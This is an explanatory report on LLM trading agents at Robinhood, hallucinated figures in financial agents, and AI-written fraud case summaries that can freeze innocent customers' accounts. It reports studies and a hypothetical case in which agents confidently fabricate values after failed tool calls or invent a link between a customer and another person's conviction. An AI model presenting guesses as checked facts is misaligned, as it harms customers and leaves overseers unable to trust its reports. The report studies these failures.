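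The first version, a public beta, covered only stocks. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* specified long positions, so an agent could buy shares and sell them again but could not bet on a fall in price. If the agent also can't borrow, a customer can lose no more than the money she has put into the account. Robinhood promised to add options and cryptocurrency later. Some options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so the separate account would protect customers less if Robinhood allowed agents to use them.

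Customers get a push notification whenever the agent makes a trade, and they can follow its activity in the app and disconnect it with one tap. Because the notification arrives after the trade, customers can use it to stop later trades but not that one. Robinhood said in May that agents would also show customers the details of an order before placing it "when appropriate".

On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which work inside its app without outside software. The customer names the agent, chooses a model and describes a strategy in plain English. In a demonstration that Roberts watched, the model choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent can use dozens of sources of market data, and customers can subscribe to more. One subscription service tracks trading by members of Congress, and another looks for stocks becoming popular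 on social media.

| | Outside agent connected through MCP | Robinhood Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Who supplies the agent | The customer, using software such as Claude or ChatGPT | Robinhood, using a model the customer picks |
| Money it can trade with | Only the separate account | Only the separate account |
| Approval before each trade | The customer can ask for it, but not everyone has the feature yet | On by default, and the customer can turn it off |

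The last row changed during the year. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* confirms that approvals are on by default for the in-app agents. The comparison site Finder reports that Robinhood was still introducing approvals for outside agents and that some customers did not have access.

Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which the product page still listed as "coming soon" at the end of October. Loops would repeat an instruction on a schedule. A customer could have her agent check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold, or run a strategy overnight. This could make approvals harder to use, since she can't approve each trade while she sleeps.

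Accounts differ on when the in-app agents would become available. Roberts wrote that all customers would have access that week, but the company's announcement the same day said the agents were "coming soon" to eligible US customers. On the October 27 results call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said customers could now trade through agents directly in the app, though the in-app functions were still at an early stage. A Chinese-language transcript of the call appears in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

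### How many people use them

By late September, more than 150,000 people, about 0.5% of Robinhood's customers, had opened agentic accounts. All of them had used the more technical MCP route, since the in-app agents were new.

Robinhood also reported that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Its wording covers any tool call, and most calls probably only read something, such as a share price or an account balance, so the number of orders could be far smaller. Roberts describes the agents as "transacting" 30 million times a day, which suggests trades. Across 150,000 accounts, the total is about 200 calls per account per day. That would be an extraordinary number of trades for a retail customer, but an agent could easily make that many calls by checking a few prices every few minutes.

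On the October call, Tenev said customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts. He stressed that these accounts start empty, so customers had to move the money there deliberately. If there were still about 150,000 accounts, the average balance was roughly $1,700. Robinhood's customers held almost $400 billion on the platform in total, so agents could trade with about 0.06% of it. Tenev also said that adoption was accelerating, but a few months of growth from zero is too little to predict where it will level off.

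These numbers suggest that many customers are trying agents with small sums. They don't show how many accounts are active, how many customers have turned approvals off, or whether the agents have made money.

### What banks and funds do in their own trading

Robinhood's customers are private individuals. Banks and investment funds trade far larger sums, for themselves or their clients, and it is much less clear what they let LLM agents do.

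A firm could use an LLM in its trading in at least three ways. The model could summarize company reports for a human trader, turn news into a number that a conventional trading program uses alongside many others, or act as an agent with a tool for sending orders. A press release about "AI in trading" could be describing any of these, but only the last involves a trading agent in the sense used here.

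Wang and Saxena write that LLM agents already manage real capital, and name the platforms RockAlpha and Composer as examples. Their review covers academic schemes, though, and Robinhood's figures cover retail customers. Neither shows whether a bank or hedge fund lets an LLM agent send orders for its own account without a person's approval. That doesn't mean none does. Jay Malavia, co-founder of a company that makes trading software for prediction markets, told the Los Angeles Times that a firm with a working trading bot would not give it away, because a trading advantage disappears once many people share it. A fund therefore has good reason to keep a successful agent secret and little reason to publicize an unsuccessful one.

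### Why past prices flatter a language model

Researchers usually measure a trading agent's returns with a backtest. They give the agent the prices and news from a past period one day at a time, record its trades, and calculate what it would have earned. Backtests are fast and inexpensive, and with care they can work well for conventional models. They are less reliable for LLMs, whose training data may include what happened during the test period.

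Suppose researchers test an agent by simulating trading in 2023, using a model whose training text runs to 2025. They show the agent only the news available on each simulated day, but the model's training text includes many articles about Nvidia, the chip maker whose shares more than tripled in 2023. In January of the simulated year, the agent buys Nvidia and cites that month's news about demand for chips. The explanation looks like foresight and the record of tool calls contains no errors, but the knowledge came from the model's training. Researchers call this training-data leakage, or look-ahead bias.

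When an agent is tested on past dates, its model may have memorized what happened next from its training text, and filtering the news feed by date doesn't remove that memory. Researchers can replace company names with labels such as "Company A", but a model may still recognize a company from its figures. It is safer to test the agent only on dates after its training text ends. If an agent earns large profits before that cutoff and none after it, memory is the likely explanation.

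Xia and colleagues compared 80 studies of trading systems. Only 50 report a basic precaution called a time-consistent split, in which all the data used to develop the strategy come from before the test period. Even in those 50, the split may apply only to the data that the researchers supplied. If the model's training text extends into the test period, the agent may still have seen what happened then.

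Other omissions can also raise the apparent return:

- **Trading costs.** Only 47 of the 80 studies report explicit transaction costs. If an agent replaces its whole portfolio every trading day and each replacement costs 0.1%, it loses about 2% a month to costs. A backtest without costs would show that 2% as profit.
- **Failed companies.** Forty-eight studies report controls for survivorship bias. A backtest that picks from the companies in an index today leaves out those that went bankrupt or shrank along the way, so even random choices do better than they would have done at the time.
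- **The price of the trade.** Forty-seven studies report how they assumed orders were filled. If an agent reads the closing price and then "buys" at that same price, the backtest has given it a trade that it could not have made. An agent that needs four minutes to decide would have missed the close.

These counts mean that a reader often can't tell whether a profit reported in a simulation would also have occurred in real trading. They don't prove that the other results are wrong, because a study may have taken a precaution without reporting it.

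### What happened in live markets

Trading in real time avoids leakage, because a model's training data can't include future news. The money can be real or simulated, as long as the prices are current. However, the evidence from individual traders is mostly anecdotal.

A Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times follows Jake Nesler, a 29-year-old software engineer who spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude how he thinks about risk and when to buy. He then let it trade in a simulated $100,000 account. In its first week, the agent decided not to buy Nvidia after the stock jumped on good earnings, which saved the account an estimated $10,000. It also lost money on a series of speculative trades.

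Over 30 days the agent returned about 7%, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gained roughly 4.5%. At times the account was down as much as 22% from an earlier peak. A fall of that size, from $100,000 to $78,000, takes a 28% gain to recover. The reported results don't include figures for trading costs or the cost of running the model.

Beating the index by 2.5 percentage points over one month could easily be luck. If a portfolio typically moves 3% a day, which would fit with drawdowns of this size, its return over 21 trading days typically varies by about 14 percentage points in either direction. With swings that large, it would take about ten years of monthly results to show with reasonable confidence that such an advantage was real.

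This makes an agent's skill hard to measure. The results have to come from after the model's training text ends, and developers replace their models every few months. A model would therefore be replaced before the test had run long enough to rule out luck.

It is also hard to separate Claude's skill from Nesler's in the 7% result, because he repeatedly overrode the agent. Left to itself, it kept choosing large, stable companies, and he pushed it toward riskier trades. The article attributes this caution to the conventional financial advice in the model's training text, which is plausible, though one trader's experience can't confirm it. Part of the 7% may also reflect the extra risk in a month when the market rose.

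Nesler also gave an agent about $30 to use on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. The agent did badly on sports and better on the price of Bitcoin, where it won about 60% of its trades, but it eventually lost everything. A trader can win most of the time and still lose money if the wins are smaller than the losses. Suppose a contract costs 65 cents and pays $1 if the prediction is right. A trader who is right 60% of the time gains 35 cents on each win and loses 65 cents on each mistake, for an average loss of 5 cents per contract.

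Published success stories are even weaker evidence, because people who lose money rarely post about it. One post on X, viewed 4.7 million times, claimed a return of 5,860% in two days on the prediction market Polymarket. Another account, run by an AI agent, later showed that the claim was impossible.

Fees make it harder for small accounts to make a profit. Many of the data services in Robinhood's app cost $10 a month after a free first month. On a $1,700 account, the agent would have to earn about 7% a year to pay for one such subscription. Roberts reports that customers also pay the standard rate for the models, except GPT-6 Luna, which is free until the end of 2026. Robinhood executives expect the cost of most transactions to be negligible, but an agent that does long research before every trade would cost more.

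Trading platforms can profit from agents whether or not their customers do. The Los Angeles Times notes that bots trade often and that exchanges depend on trading volume. The spread of agents among brokers and exchanges is therefore good evidence of demand, but not of returns higher than an index fund's.

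## How false figures get into an agent's reasoning

Before an agent acts on a figure, a tool returns it and the model reads it, combines it with other figures and may summarize the result. Each step can introduce an error, and a false figure can also come from a source outside the agent.

### The model fills a gap after a failed tool call

Suppose a customer paid the same account every month last winter. When she pays it again, the bank's agent requests her payments for the past year, but the database returns only the latest three months and reports no error. The agent finds no earlier payment to the account and writes that she has never paid it before.

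To test how agents react to faults like this, Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents tasks involving files, databases and web services, and set a tool to fail in each of 2,100 runs. In 17.3% of the runs, the agent confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer. The share was 15.3% when the tool refused access and 38.3% when it returned only part of the data, which is harder to notice than a refusal because part of a table can look complete. The true rate for incomplete data is probably higher than 38.3%, because in 84 of the runs meant to test it, the fault left the tool's reply unchanged.

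DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed similar shares of the tasks correctly (67.6% and 62.9%), but DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 5.5% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%. An agent's success rate therefore does not reliably predict what it does when it fails.

Most agents accepted the bad data straight away. When the data were partial or garbled, the agent repeated the request at most once in 91% of runs. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning. An instruction never to make up values lowered the overall fabrication rate to 13.7%, but it did not help with partial data, where the agent had not noticed that anything was missing.

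### The model recalls an old number

An LLM can also use outdated figures from its training text. Suppose a manufacturer whose shares trade at $50 paid a dividend of $0.40 a quarter for years, then cut it to $0.10 last month. The agent has the new filing, but its LLM still uses $0.40 to calculate the dividend yield. It gets 3.2% a year instead of 0.8%, so the stock looks like a good source of income.

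The $0.40 is both stale and fabricated. It would be only stale if an old filing among the agent's documents also contained it.

The experiments on failed tools do not cover outdated figures recalled from training. Sethi and colleagues used fictional accounts and companies so that the model could not already know the answers. An agent that works on well-known companies can make the same errors as in their test and can also recall an outdated figure.

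### The model takes the wrong period, unit or company

An agent can retrieve a real, current figure that is for the wrong period or measure. *FinRetrieval* (2026) tested agents that look up company figures in a database and found that their most common error was confusing periods. If a company's fiscal year begins in July, its first quarter runs from July to September, but an agent that searches for "Q1" without the word "fiscal" may get the figure for January to March. Agents also picked the total for the year so far instead of the quarter, or total revenue instead of net revenue.

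Units cause similar errors. Companies often list amounts in thousands of dollars, so a revenue of 48,750 in such a table means $48.75 million. An agent that misses the note about units at the top of the table will be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

To find the right company, an agent may need to know how several companies are related. *NumTrace* (2026) tested agents on the forms that large investment managers use to report their holdings. The agents usually did well on questions about one manager's position, but got most answers wrong when they had to combine a manager's holding with those of its affiliates.

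*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about US company filings. Accuracy fell by 18.60% when the questions moved from a single document to several years of one company's filings, and by 14.35% when they required a comparison between companies. The paper attributes these drops partly to models mixing up periods and companies. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the tested models, also wrote questions for the test and was one of its three judges, so the results for individual models deserve some caution.

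### The model miscalculates

If a company's earnings per share rise from $1.10 to $1.30, the increase is 18%. A model that divides the difference by the new figure instead of the old one gets 15%. An LLM that does arithmetic in its own text can also write a wrong digit. A calculator tool prevents that error, but it doesn't catch a wrong formula.

*FinVerify* (2026) sorted 190 errors from financial agents by cause. In 76%, the cited source either did not contain the value or contradicted it. Another 17% came from a wrong formula, definition or interpretation. Arithmetic mistakes, wrong periods and comparisons of mismatched figures together made up the other 7%.

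The apparent conflict with *FinRetrieval*, where periods were important, may arise because the tasks differed and *FinVerify* assigned each error to a single category. If an agent cites this year's report for a number from last year's, the error could count as either a wrong period or a value missing from the source.

### A summary drops a qualification

Filings are long, so many systems have one model summarize them and another decide from the summary. The summary can mislead without containing a false statement. On one earnings call, Lockheed Martin's management discussed possible work on Golden Dome, the US missile defense program, but called the opportunity fluid and said it could not yet put a number on it. If a summary mentions the opportunity but omits the uncertainty, the company looks like a better investment.

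*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries change a decision. LLMs summarized management's discussion of results from 300 quarterly filings by S&P 100 companies, and 297 earnings call transcripts, each to about 4% of its original length. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then rated the stock bearish, neutral or bullish, once from the full text and once from the summary.

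Gemini's decision changed for 33.0% of filings and 23.9% of calls when it read summaries by GPT-5.4 mini instead of the full text, compared with 11.0% and 8.8% when it read the full text again. Claude Haiku 4.5, a second decision model, gave similar results for the summaries (29.9% and 25.9%).

The model sometimes gave a different answer when it reread the same text, and the rate of those changes measures its instability. The additional changes with summaries, roughly 22 percentage points for filings with Gemini, come from information that the summary left out or weighted differently. Neither number measures how often the model fabricated information, because a summary can change the answer even if every sentence in it is true. A move from neutral to bullish counts as a change, as does one from "buy" to "sell".

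A decision based on the full text isn't necessarily right either. Lee and colleagues also tried their method in a commercial system that forecasts stock returns. Forecasts based on plain summaries were worse than those based on the full filings. A more careful procedure, which compared two models' summaries against the source, produced summaries that improved a standard measure of forecast quality by 8.3% over the full filings.

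The loss of caveats, comparisons and similar context explains part of the effect. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers restored this context, 37% of the changed decisions reverted to the original, compared with 16 to 19% when they added routine text or random facts. Asking the model to keep such context, without allowing more bullet points, reduced the share of decisions that changed for filings from 33.0% to 21.3%.

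Giving the agent the full filing does not guarantee that a warning affects its decision. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) removed one real disclosure from each of 20 filings. When the disclosure was clearly negative, removing it from an excerpt of about 1,500 words made the model's judgment slightly more favorable. Removing it from the complete filing had no measurable effect, even though the model could find the disclosure in all 20 filings when asked. The analysis was exploratory and the effect in the excerpts was small, but the results suggest that a model can find a warning when asked and still not use it in its judgment.

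### An outside source is false

Sometimes the agent reads the source correctly, but the source is wrong. *FinRetrieval* traced 22 errors, about 4% of the total, to the data itself, including mislabeled data series. If a database lists a company's operating profit as its net profit, even a careful agent will repeat the mistake.

A model becomes more vulnerable to bad data when a developer tells it to rely on its tools instead of recalling old numbers. Sethi and colleagues cite earlier research in which altered documents overrode facts a model had known correctly. In their own test, an instruction to base answers on the tool's value raised the share of dishonest answers from 10.2% to 14.1%. Fabrication also rose in three other models, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

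### Why training and scoring reward a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrication to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate a large body of text, which teaches it regular patterns such as spelling. A small company's dividend in a particular year follows no such pattern. If that figure appeared in the text once or never, the model can write a plausible amount without being able to tell whether it is right.

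The researchers show mathematically that producing only true statements is harder than telling true statements from false ones:

Share of false statements produced ≳ 2 × share of statements wrongly classified as true or false

A simpler estimate covers facts without a pattern. If 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The estimate doesn't apply directly to a finished product, because later training can teach the model to decline to answer.

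In the second stage, developers improve the model and compare it with others on standard tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

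They propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and deducting points for mistakes accordingly:

Penalty for a wrong answer = t ÷ (1 − t), where t is the required confidence

If t is 90%, a mistake loses nine points. At 60% confidence, answering scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, so the model does better by declining. At 95% confidence, answering scores an average of half a point, so the model should answer.

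OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the same research, compares two of the company's models on general-knowledge questions.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty for mistakes | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, one point off per mistake | −51 | −4 |

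A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

Access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that this kind of scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer. A trading agent is in the same position when its data service returns an empty earnings field.

Scoring is probably not the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so models learn to sound sure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical argument that every LLM will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

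Sethi and colleagues' results fit the idea that models lack a good alternative to answering. They examined the standard instructions in nine software packages for building agents and found no guidance on what to do when a tool failed. When they required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Without that requirement, only one of 5,111 responses gave a value with a warning.

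Better scoring would help less with incomplete data. An agent that mistakes half a table for the whole table has no reason to be uncertain, so it isn't guessing.

### Error rates on financial documents

*FAITH* (2025) tested models on the annual reports of S&P 500 companies. The table sets its results beside two from 2026.

| Study | Model | Task | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FAITH* | Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Numerical questions that take several steps | 10–20% |
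| *NumTrace* | All agents tested | One investment manager's holding | 0–12.2% |
| *NumTrace* | All agents tested | Combined holding of a manager and its affiliates | 51.5–58.1% |
| *FinVerify* | Agents on the Agent Finance Reasoning benchmark | Financial questions, without *FinVerify*'s checks | 53.2% of accepted claims |

These rates include misread tables, wrong formulas and invented numbers, so the rate of fabrication alone must be lower. They also depend heavily on the task. *NumTrace* used the same type of form for both of its tasks, yet the agents' error rates were several times higher for combined holdings. That result comes from only nine groups of managers, and the true error rate may be even higher, because an expert who reviewed 14 of the answers that had passed judged 11 of them wrong.

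The two models in *FAITH* are from 2025, and current models would probably do better on the same questions. But in the 2026 results, agents still made many errors on harder questions.

### How small error rates add up

An agent that makes few errors per step can still make one in many of its cases. If each step has a probability p of an error, the probability of at least one error in n steps is:

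1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, its chance of making at least one error in 20 steps is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. At 5% per step, it is 64%. To keep the risk over 20 steps below 5%, the agent could make an error in only about one step in 390.

The formula can also combine a tool's reliability with a model's. Suppose a data service returns incomplete data in 1% of requests, and the agent gives a false answer in 38.3% of those cases, as in Kaynar and colleagues' test. The error rate per request is then 0.383%, and the chance of at least one false answer over 20 requests is about 7%.

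This assumes that errors are independent, so an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another. In practice, steps often share a source. If all 20 steps use the same price, and it is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error is only 1%, but when it happens, all 20 steps are wrong. However the errors are related, a 1% error rate in each of 20 steps gives a chance of at least one error between 1% and 20%.

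An early error can also cause later ones. If the agent gets a company's debt wrong in step 3, the debt ratio it calculates in step 8 and the recommendation it makes in step 15 may be wrong too. These later errors make the result worse, but they don't change the probability of at least one error, because the first has already happened.

Checks reduce the risk if they catch errors before the agent uses the figure. If a check after every step catches 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the risk over 20 steps falls from 18% to about 4%. This assumes that the check works equally well at every step, but a model that checks for hallucinations may do worse on long documents. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) cites an earlier test on US company filings in which detection became less reliable as the text grew longer. Checks can also fail because they rely on the same false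 data as the agent. If both use the same outdated price, the check will confirm the figure at all 20 steps.

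## What a false fact does in a fraud case

A fraud investigation produces a series of records, and staff often work from the newest one without checking the original source. A false fact in an agent's case summary can therefore affect the customer's risk rating and the decision to restrict her account, and it can appear in a report to the authorities.

### From a news article to a frozen account

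Suppose Maria Lopez, a 34-year-old customer, pays a builder $4,800 and then $1,500. She had never paid him before, so the scoring model raises an alert. The bank's agent searches the news and finds an article about a different Maria Lopez, who is 61 and was convicted of invoice fraud in 2019.

The agent writes in its case summary that the customer has a 2019 conviction for invoice fraud. The article about the conviction is accurate, but the agent made up the connection to this customer. The screening system by Chernakov and colleagues could make the same mistake when two people share a name.

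Next, the bank updates the customer's risk rating. Her file now contains the entry "fraud conviction: yes", with no link to the article and no mention of the other woman's age. If the bank's rules put anyone with a fraud conviction in the highest risk category, and it uses a lower alert threshold for high-risk customers, her next ordinary payment is more likely to start another investigation.

A second rule freezes the account of any high-risk customer with an open alert. Lopez's salary still arrives, but she can't pay her rent. Without the conviction, an investigator would have seen a customer paying a builder and might have closed the alert after one phone call.

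The bank must also decide whether to file a suspicious activity report. Under the US rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must report activity of at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the activity has no apparent lawful purpose. The threshold applies to combined amounts, so Lopez's two payments can exceed it together although neither does alone. The bank normally has 30 days to file after it first detects the suspicious facts.

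An agent may draft the report's written account of the suspicious activity. Nie and colleagues describe a drafting system whose output needs human review before the bank submits it. The reviewer could catch the mistake by opening the article, but may have little reason to do so if the summary looks complete.

### How the agent's text comes to look like evidence

Each new record makes the mistake harder to see. An investigator who reads the case summary can still compare the woman's age with the customer's. A colleague who sees only the risk rating can't, and a police officer who reads the report may assume the bank checked a court register.

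The US rule requires banks to keep the documents supporting a report for five years, and it treats those documents as filed with the report. If a bank includes the agent's generated summary among them, that summary has the same status as a bank statement. No official format exists for marking what a model wrote. According to *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026), the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives these reports, gives no guidance on using AI model output in the written account.

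Other agents can make the same mistake as human readers. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes an agent that must cite evidence for its claims, and this evidence can include notes from similar past cases. The agents in *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) draft suspicious activity reports, and one checks new drafts for consistency with reports the company approved earlier.

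If Lopez's case summary goes into a store like this, the agent can cite it as evidence of the conviction when her next payment raises an alert. After a few alerts, the bank may have several documents that seem to confirm one another but all depend on the same article.

Chernakov and colleagues write that their system's written justifications give a bank "defensible evidence of due diligence". The justifications record that the bank searched and what the model concluded. This record may help the bank defend its process, but it doesn't make the model's conclusion about the customer more likely to be true.

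### How often AI-written case reports lack support

Torres and colleagues measured how well an LLM's explanations matched the evidence it cited. They worked mainly with 20,000 synthetic alerts modeled on data from the Danish bank Spar Nord, and planned to reserve the latest fifth for testing. They compared three systems. The first was an LLM that saw only the alert and the related transactions. The second also retrieved customer details, bank policies and past cases. The third added a check that changed or removed an important fact to see whether the verdict changed as it should.

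| | LLM alone | With retrieved evidence | With retrieved evidence and the added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that pointed to a real item of evidence | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited evidence contained the names and numbers in them | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Rate of wrong amounts, dates or thresholds | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Rate of claims about policies that did not exist | 14% | 5% | 2% |

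Access to evidence made the largest difference, but the cited evidence still did not support 12% of the best system's sentences, or about one sentence per ten-sentence explanation on average. Some of these sentences may have been true, because the test measured only whether the cited evidence supported them.

The test could also miss the mistake in Lopez's case. It counted a sentence as supported if the cited evidence contained the same names and numbers, and the article contains the name Maria Lopez, the conviction and the year 2019. The support rate can therefore be high even if there are many mistakes about identity.

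The researchers also removed an important piece of evidence and checked whether the model stopped citing it and adjusted its reasoning. The best system scored 0.76 out of 1, and the LLM alone scored 0.39. A bank that deletes a false article from a customer's file should therefore run the investigation again and check the new result, because the agent may not fully adjust.

Naik and colleagues first had models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 write drafts directly from money-laundering case data. The drafts were coherent in simple cases. In complex cases, the models invented transactions and contacts between people, even when told not to add information. Checking and correcting the drafts took all the time the models had saved. The paper cites hallucination rates above 20–30%, but these come from earlier research on LLMs, not from measurements of these drafts.

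The researchers then built their system of several agents and asked six investigators at a financial technology company to rate its drafts. The drafts averaged 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The paper converts the efficiency rating to 61% and presents it as time saved, but the rating is an opinion about usefulness, and nobody timed the work. The ratings also don't measure how often the drafts contained false statements, and Lopez's supposed conviction could even make a draft seem more complete.

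A larger evaluation has a similar gap. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review, describes a test of agents on 500 credit-card fraud investigations. The test focused on whether the agents recovered the evidence and reasoned consistently, but an agent can reason consistently from a false premise. The review recommends also testing whether a case report is faithful to its evidence and whether it leads people to accept the system's conclusion too readily (automation bias).

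None of these results includes a case where an invented statement led a bank to freeze a real customer's account. They show that the first step in Lopez's case is plausible, but not how often banks make this mistake or how often their staff catch it.

### Blocking an innocent customer or missing a crime

An invented fact can also make a criminal look innocent. Suppose a money mule's account receives money from nine strangers, and the agent finds a registered furniture shop whose owner has the same name as the account holder. The agent writes that the payments are probably from the shop's customers and closes the alert.

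The two mistakes have the same cause, but the mule has no reason to complain. The victims may report the fraud to their own banks, which then have to connect it to this account. If the money came from drug sales, there may be no victim to report it.

| | Bank freezes an innocent customer's account | Bank reports an innocent customer | Bank closes a real crime as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to notice | The customer | An investigator who checks the facts | A victim, another bank or the police |
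| How soon | When a payment fails, often within days | Possibly never | After days or months, or never |
| What the bank can still do | Lift the freeze and correct the risk rating | Send the authorities a correction | Reopen the case and file a late report |
| What it can't undo | A missed rent payment and its consequences | Anything the authorities have already done with the report | Transfers of money that is now out of reach |

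A bank that judges its agent by customer complaints will therefore see many of the wrongful freezes but few of the missed crimes. To find the missed crimes, it has to reinvestigate a sample of the alerts the agent closed.

Both mistakes are common in tests even when the agent has invented nothing. The best system in Torres and colleagues' test was right 53% of the time when it escalated an alert, and it missed 25% of the suspicious alerts. Sharma's agent wrongly cleared frauds because it misjudged real evidence, so those errors don't show how often a hallucination leads to a missed crime.

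US law gives banks a reason to prefer filing a mistaken report over missing a required one. A bank that fails to file a required report may violate the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, but it has broad protection from civil liability for the reports it does file. FinCEN (2010) describes this protection as a way to encourage reporting. If an investigator isn't sure that the conviction belongs to Lopez, filing is safer for the bank, although Lopez would be the one harmed by a mistake.

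US financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, or nearly 13,000 a day. Investigators can't examine all of them in depth, so a false report may stay on file unchecked. It could matter years later, when a search for Lopez's name brings it up in another case.

### What a US bank may tell the customer

A US bank must not disclose a suspicious activity report or anything that would reveal that one exists. Even under subpoena, the bank must refuse to produce the report and must notify FinCEN. The rule also restricts disclosure by government authorities. This secrecy keeps suspects from destroying evidence or moving their money, and it protects the people who file reports. It also means Lopez can't read the report and point out that the conviction belongs to someone else.

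However, the secrecy doesn't cover the facts behind the report. In NCUA's *Joint Statement Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications* (2026), FinCEN and four US banking regulators say that a bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of suspicious transactions with the customer. It may also ask her what a payment is for and tell her that it restricted her account because of suspected fraud. All of this is lawful as long as the bank doesn't reveal that a report exists.

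The bank could therefore ask Lopez for more proof of identity or, with careful wording, whether she is the woman in the article. But the statement creates no new requirements, so a cautious bank can still say very little. If staff ask only about the $6,300, she can send them the builder's invoices and get her account back, but the false conviction stays in her file because she doesn't know it's there to correct.

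The customer may find it especially hard to get the agent's case summary. A bank can share underlying documents such as the news article, but a summary that recommends filing a report could reveal that the report exists. She might then see the accurate article but not the false sentence the agent based on it.

### How a British customer got to see the reports

The United Kingdom also restricts what banks may reveal, but its rule depends more on the likely effect of the disclosure. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, bank staff commit the crime of tipping off if they reveal a report or an investigation and this is likely to prejudice the investigation. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine. In 2026 the Court of Appeal considered the scope of the offense for the first time and confirmed that it is broad, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies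 scope of POCA “tipping off” offence*.

A customer may be able to see a bank's report about them once disclosure no longer threatens an investigation. David Lonsdale, a barrister, had seven accounts with the British bank NatWest. Legal Futures' *Barrister wins right to see reports his bank made to police* says the bank froze one of them for eight days in March 2017 and all of them that December, each time while reporting him to the National Crime Agency. It then gave notice that it would close the accounts. According to the judgment published by The National Archives, the bank wrote that its decision was final and that it would not discuss it.

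Lonsdale sued, and in July 2018 the High Court ordered the bank to give him the reports within 14 days, during which the National Crime Agency could ask for a change to the order. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2018) concludes that a bank's suspicions about a customer may count as the customer's personal data, and that disclosing an old report isn't necessarily tipping off. Parliament has since replaced the data protection law that applied in the case, so a customer today would rely on newer provisions.

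The case shows how long a correction can take, although it involved no known AI system or hallucination. Lonsdale, who had legal training, waited 16 months from the first freeze for the court's order. Most customers would find it harder to bring such a case, and many would not know that a report existed.

In *Lonsdale v National Westminster Bank Plc*, the key issue in the contract claim was whether the bank's employees had a genuine suspicion. An employee who sincerely believes a false report of a conviction might meet that test. It is less clear what a court would decide if an agent formed the suspicion and an employee approved the freeze without reading the article.

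## What a false figure does in a trading account

A false figure in a trading account can lead to a purchase after a single calculation, while false information in a fraud case usually passes through several records before it harms a customer.

### From invented earnings to a loss

One common way to value a share is to multiply the company's earnings per share by the price-to-earnings ratio of similar companies. Suppose a share costs $42, the company earned $2.00 per share last year, and similar companies trade at 20 times earnings. By this method the share is worth $40, so an agent with the right figures wouldn't buy it.

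Now suppose the data service returns an empty earnings field and the agent's model writes $2.60. The agent values the share at 20 × $2.60 = $52, which is 24% above its price, and invests $50,000. Over the following weeks the price falls to $40. The loss is:

$50,000 × ($42 − $40) ÷ $42 = $2,381

The invented figure was 30% too high, but an error of just over 5% could have led to the same purchase. Any earnings figure above $2.10 gives a value above $42, which makes this overpriced share look cheap.

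The falling price doesn't correct the mistake. If $2.60 is still in the agent's notes, the agent still values the share at $52, so the share looks like a better bargain at $40 than it did at $42, and the agent may buy more. A rule that sells any stock once it falls 8% below its purchase price wouldn't trigger until the price reached $38.64.

The price could also rise to $45 for unrelated reasons. The account would then gain $3,571, and the customer would have little reason to check the earnings figure.

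If the broker caps each holding at $5,000, the loss at a share price of $40 is only about $238. The cap limits the loss even if nobody knows that the earnings figure is false, but it does not detect the error. If the same fault affects the earnings figures of ten companies, the agent can still put $5,000 into each. It would lose about $2,381 in total if all ten shares fell by the same percentage.

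### A month of trading on fake news

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured how false data affects a whole portfolio. Two agents, each given $5,000, traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks in a simulation covering October 1 to October 31. One agent was adaptive and the other was procedural, with fixed stages.

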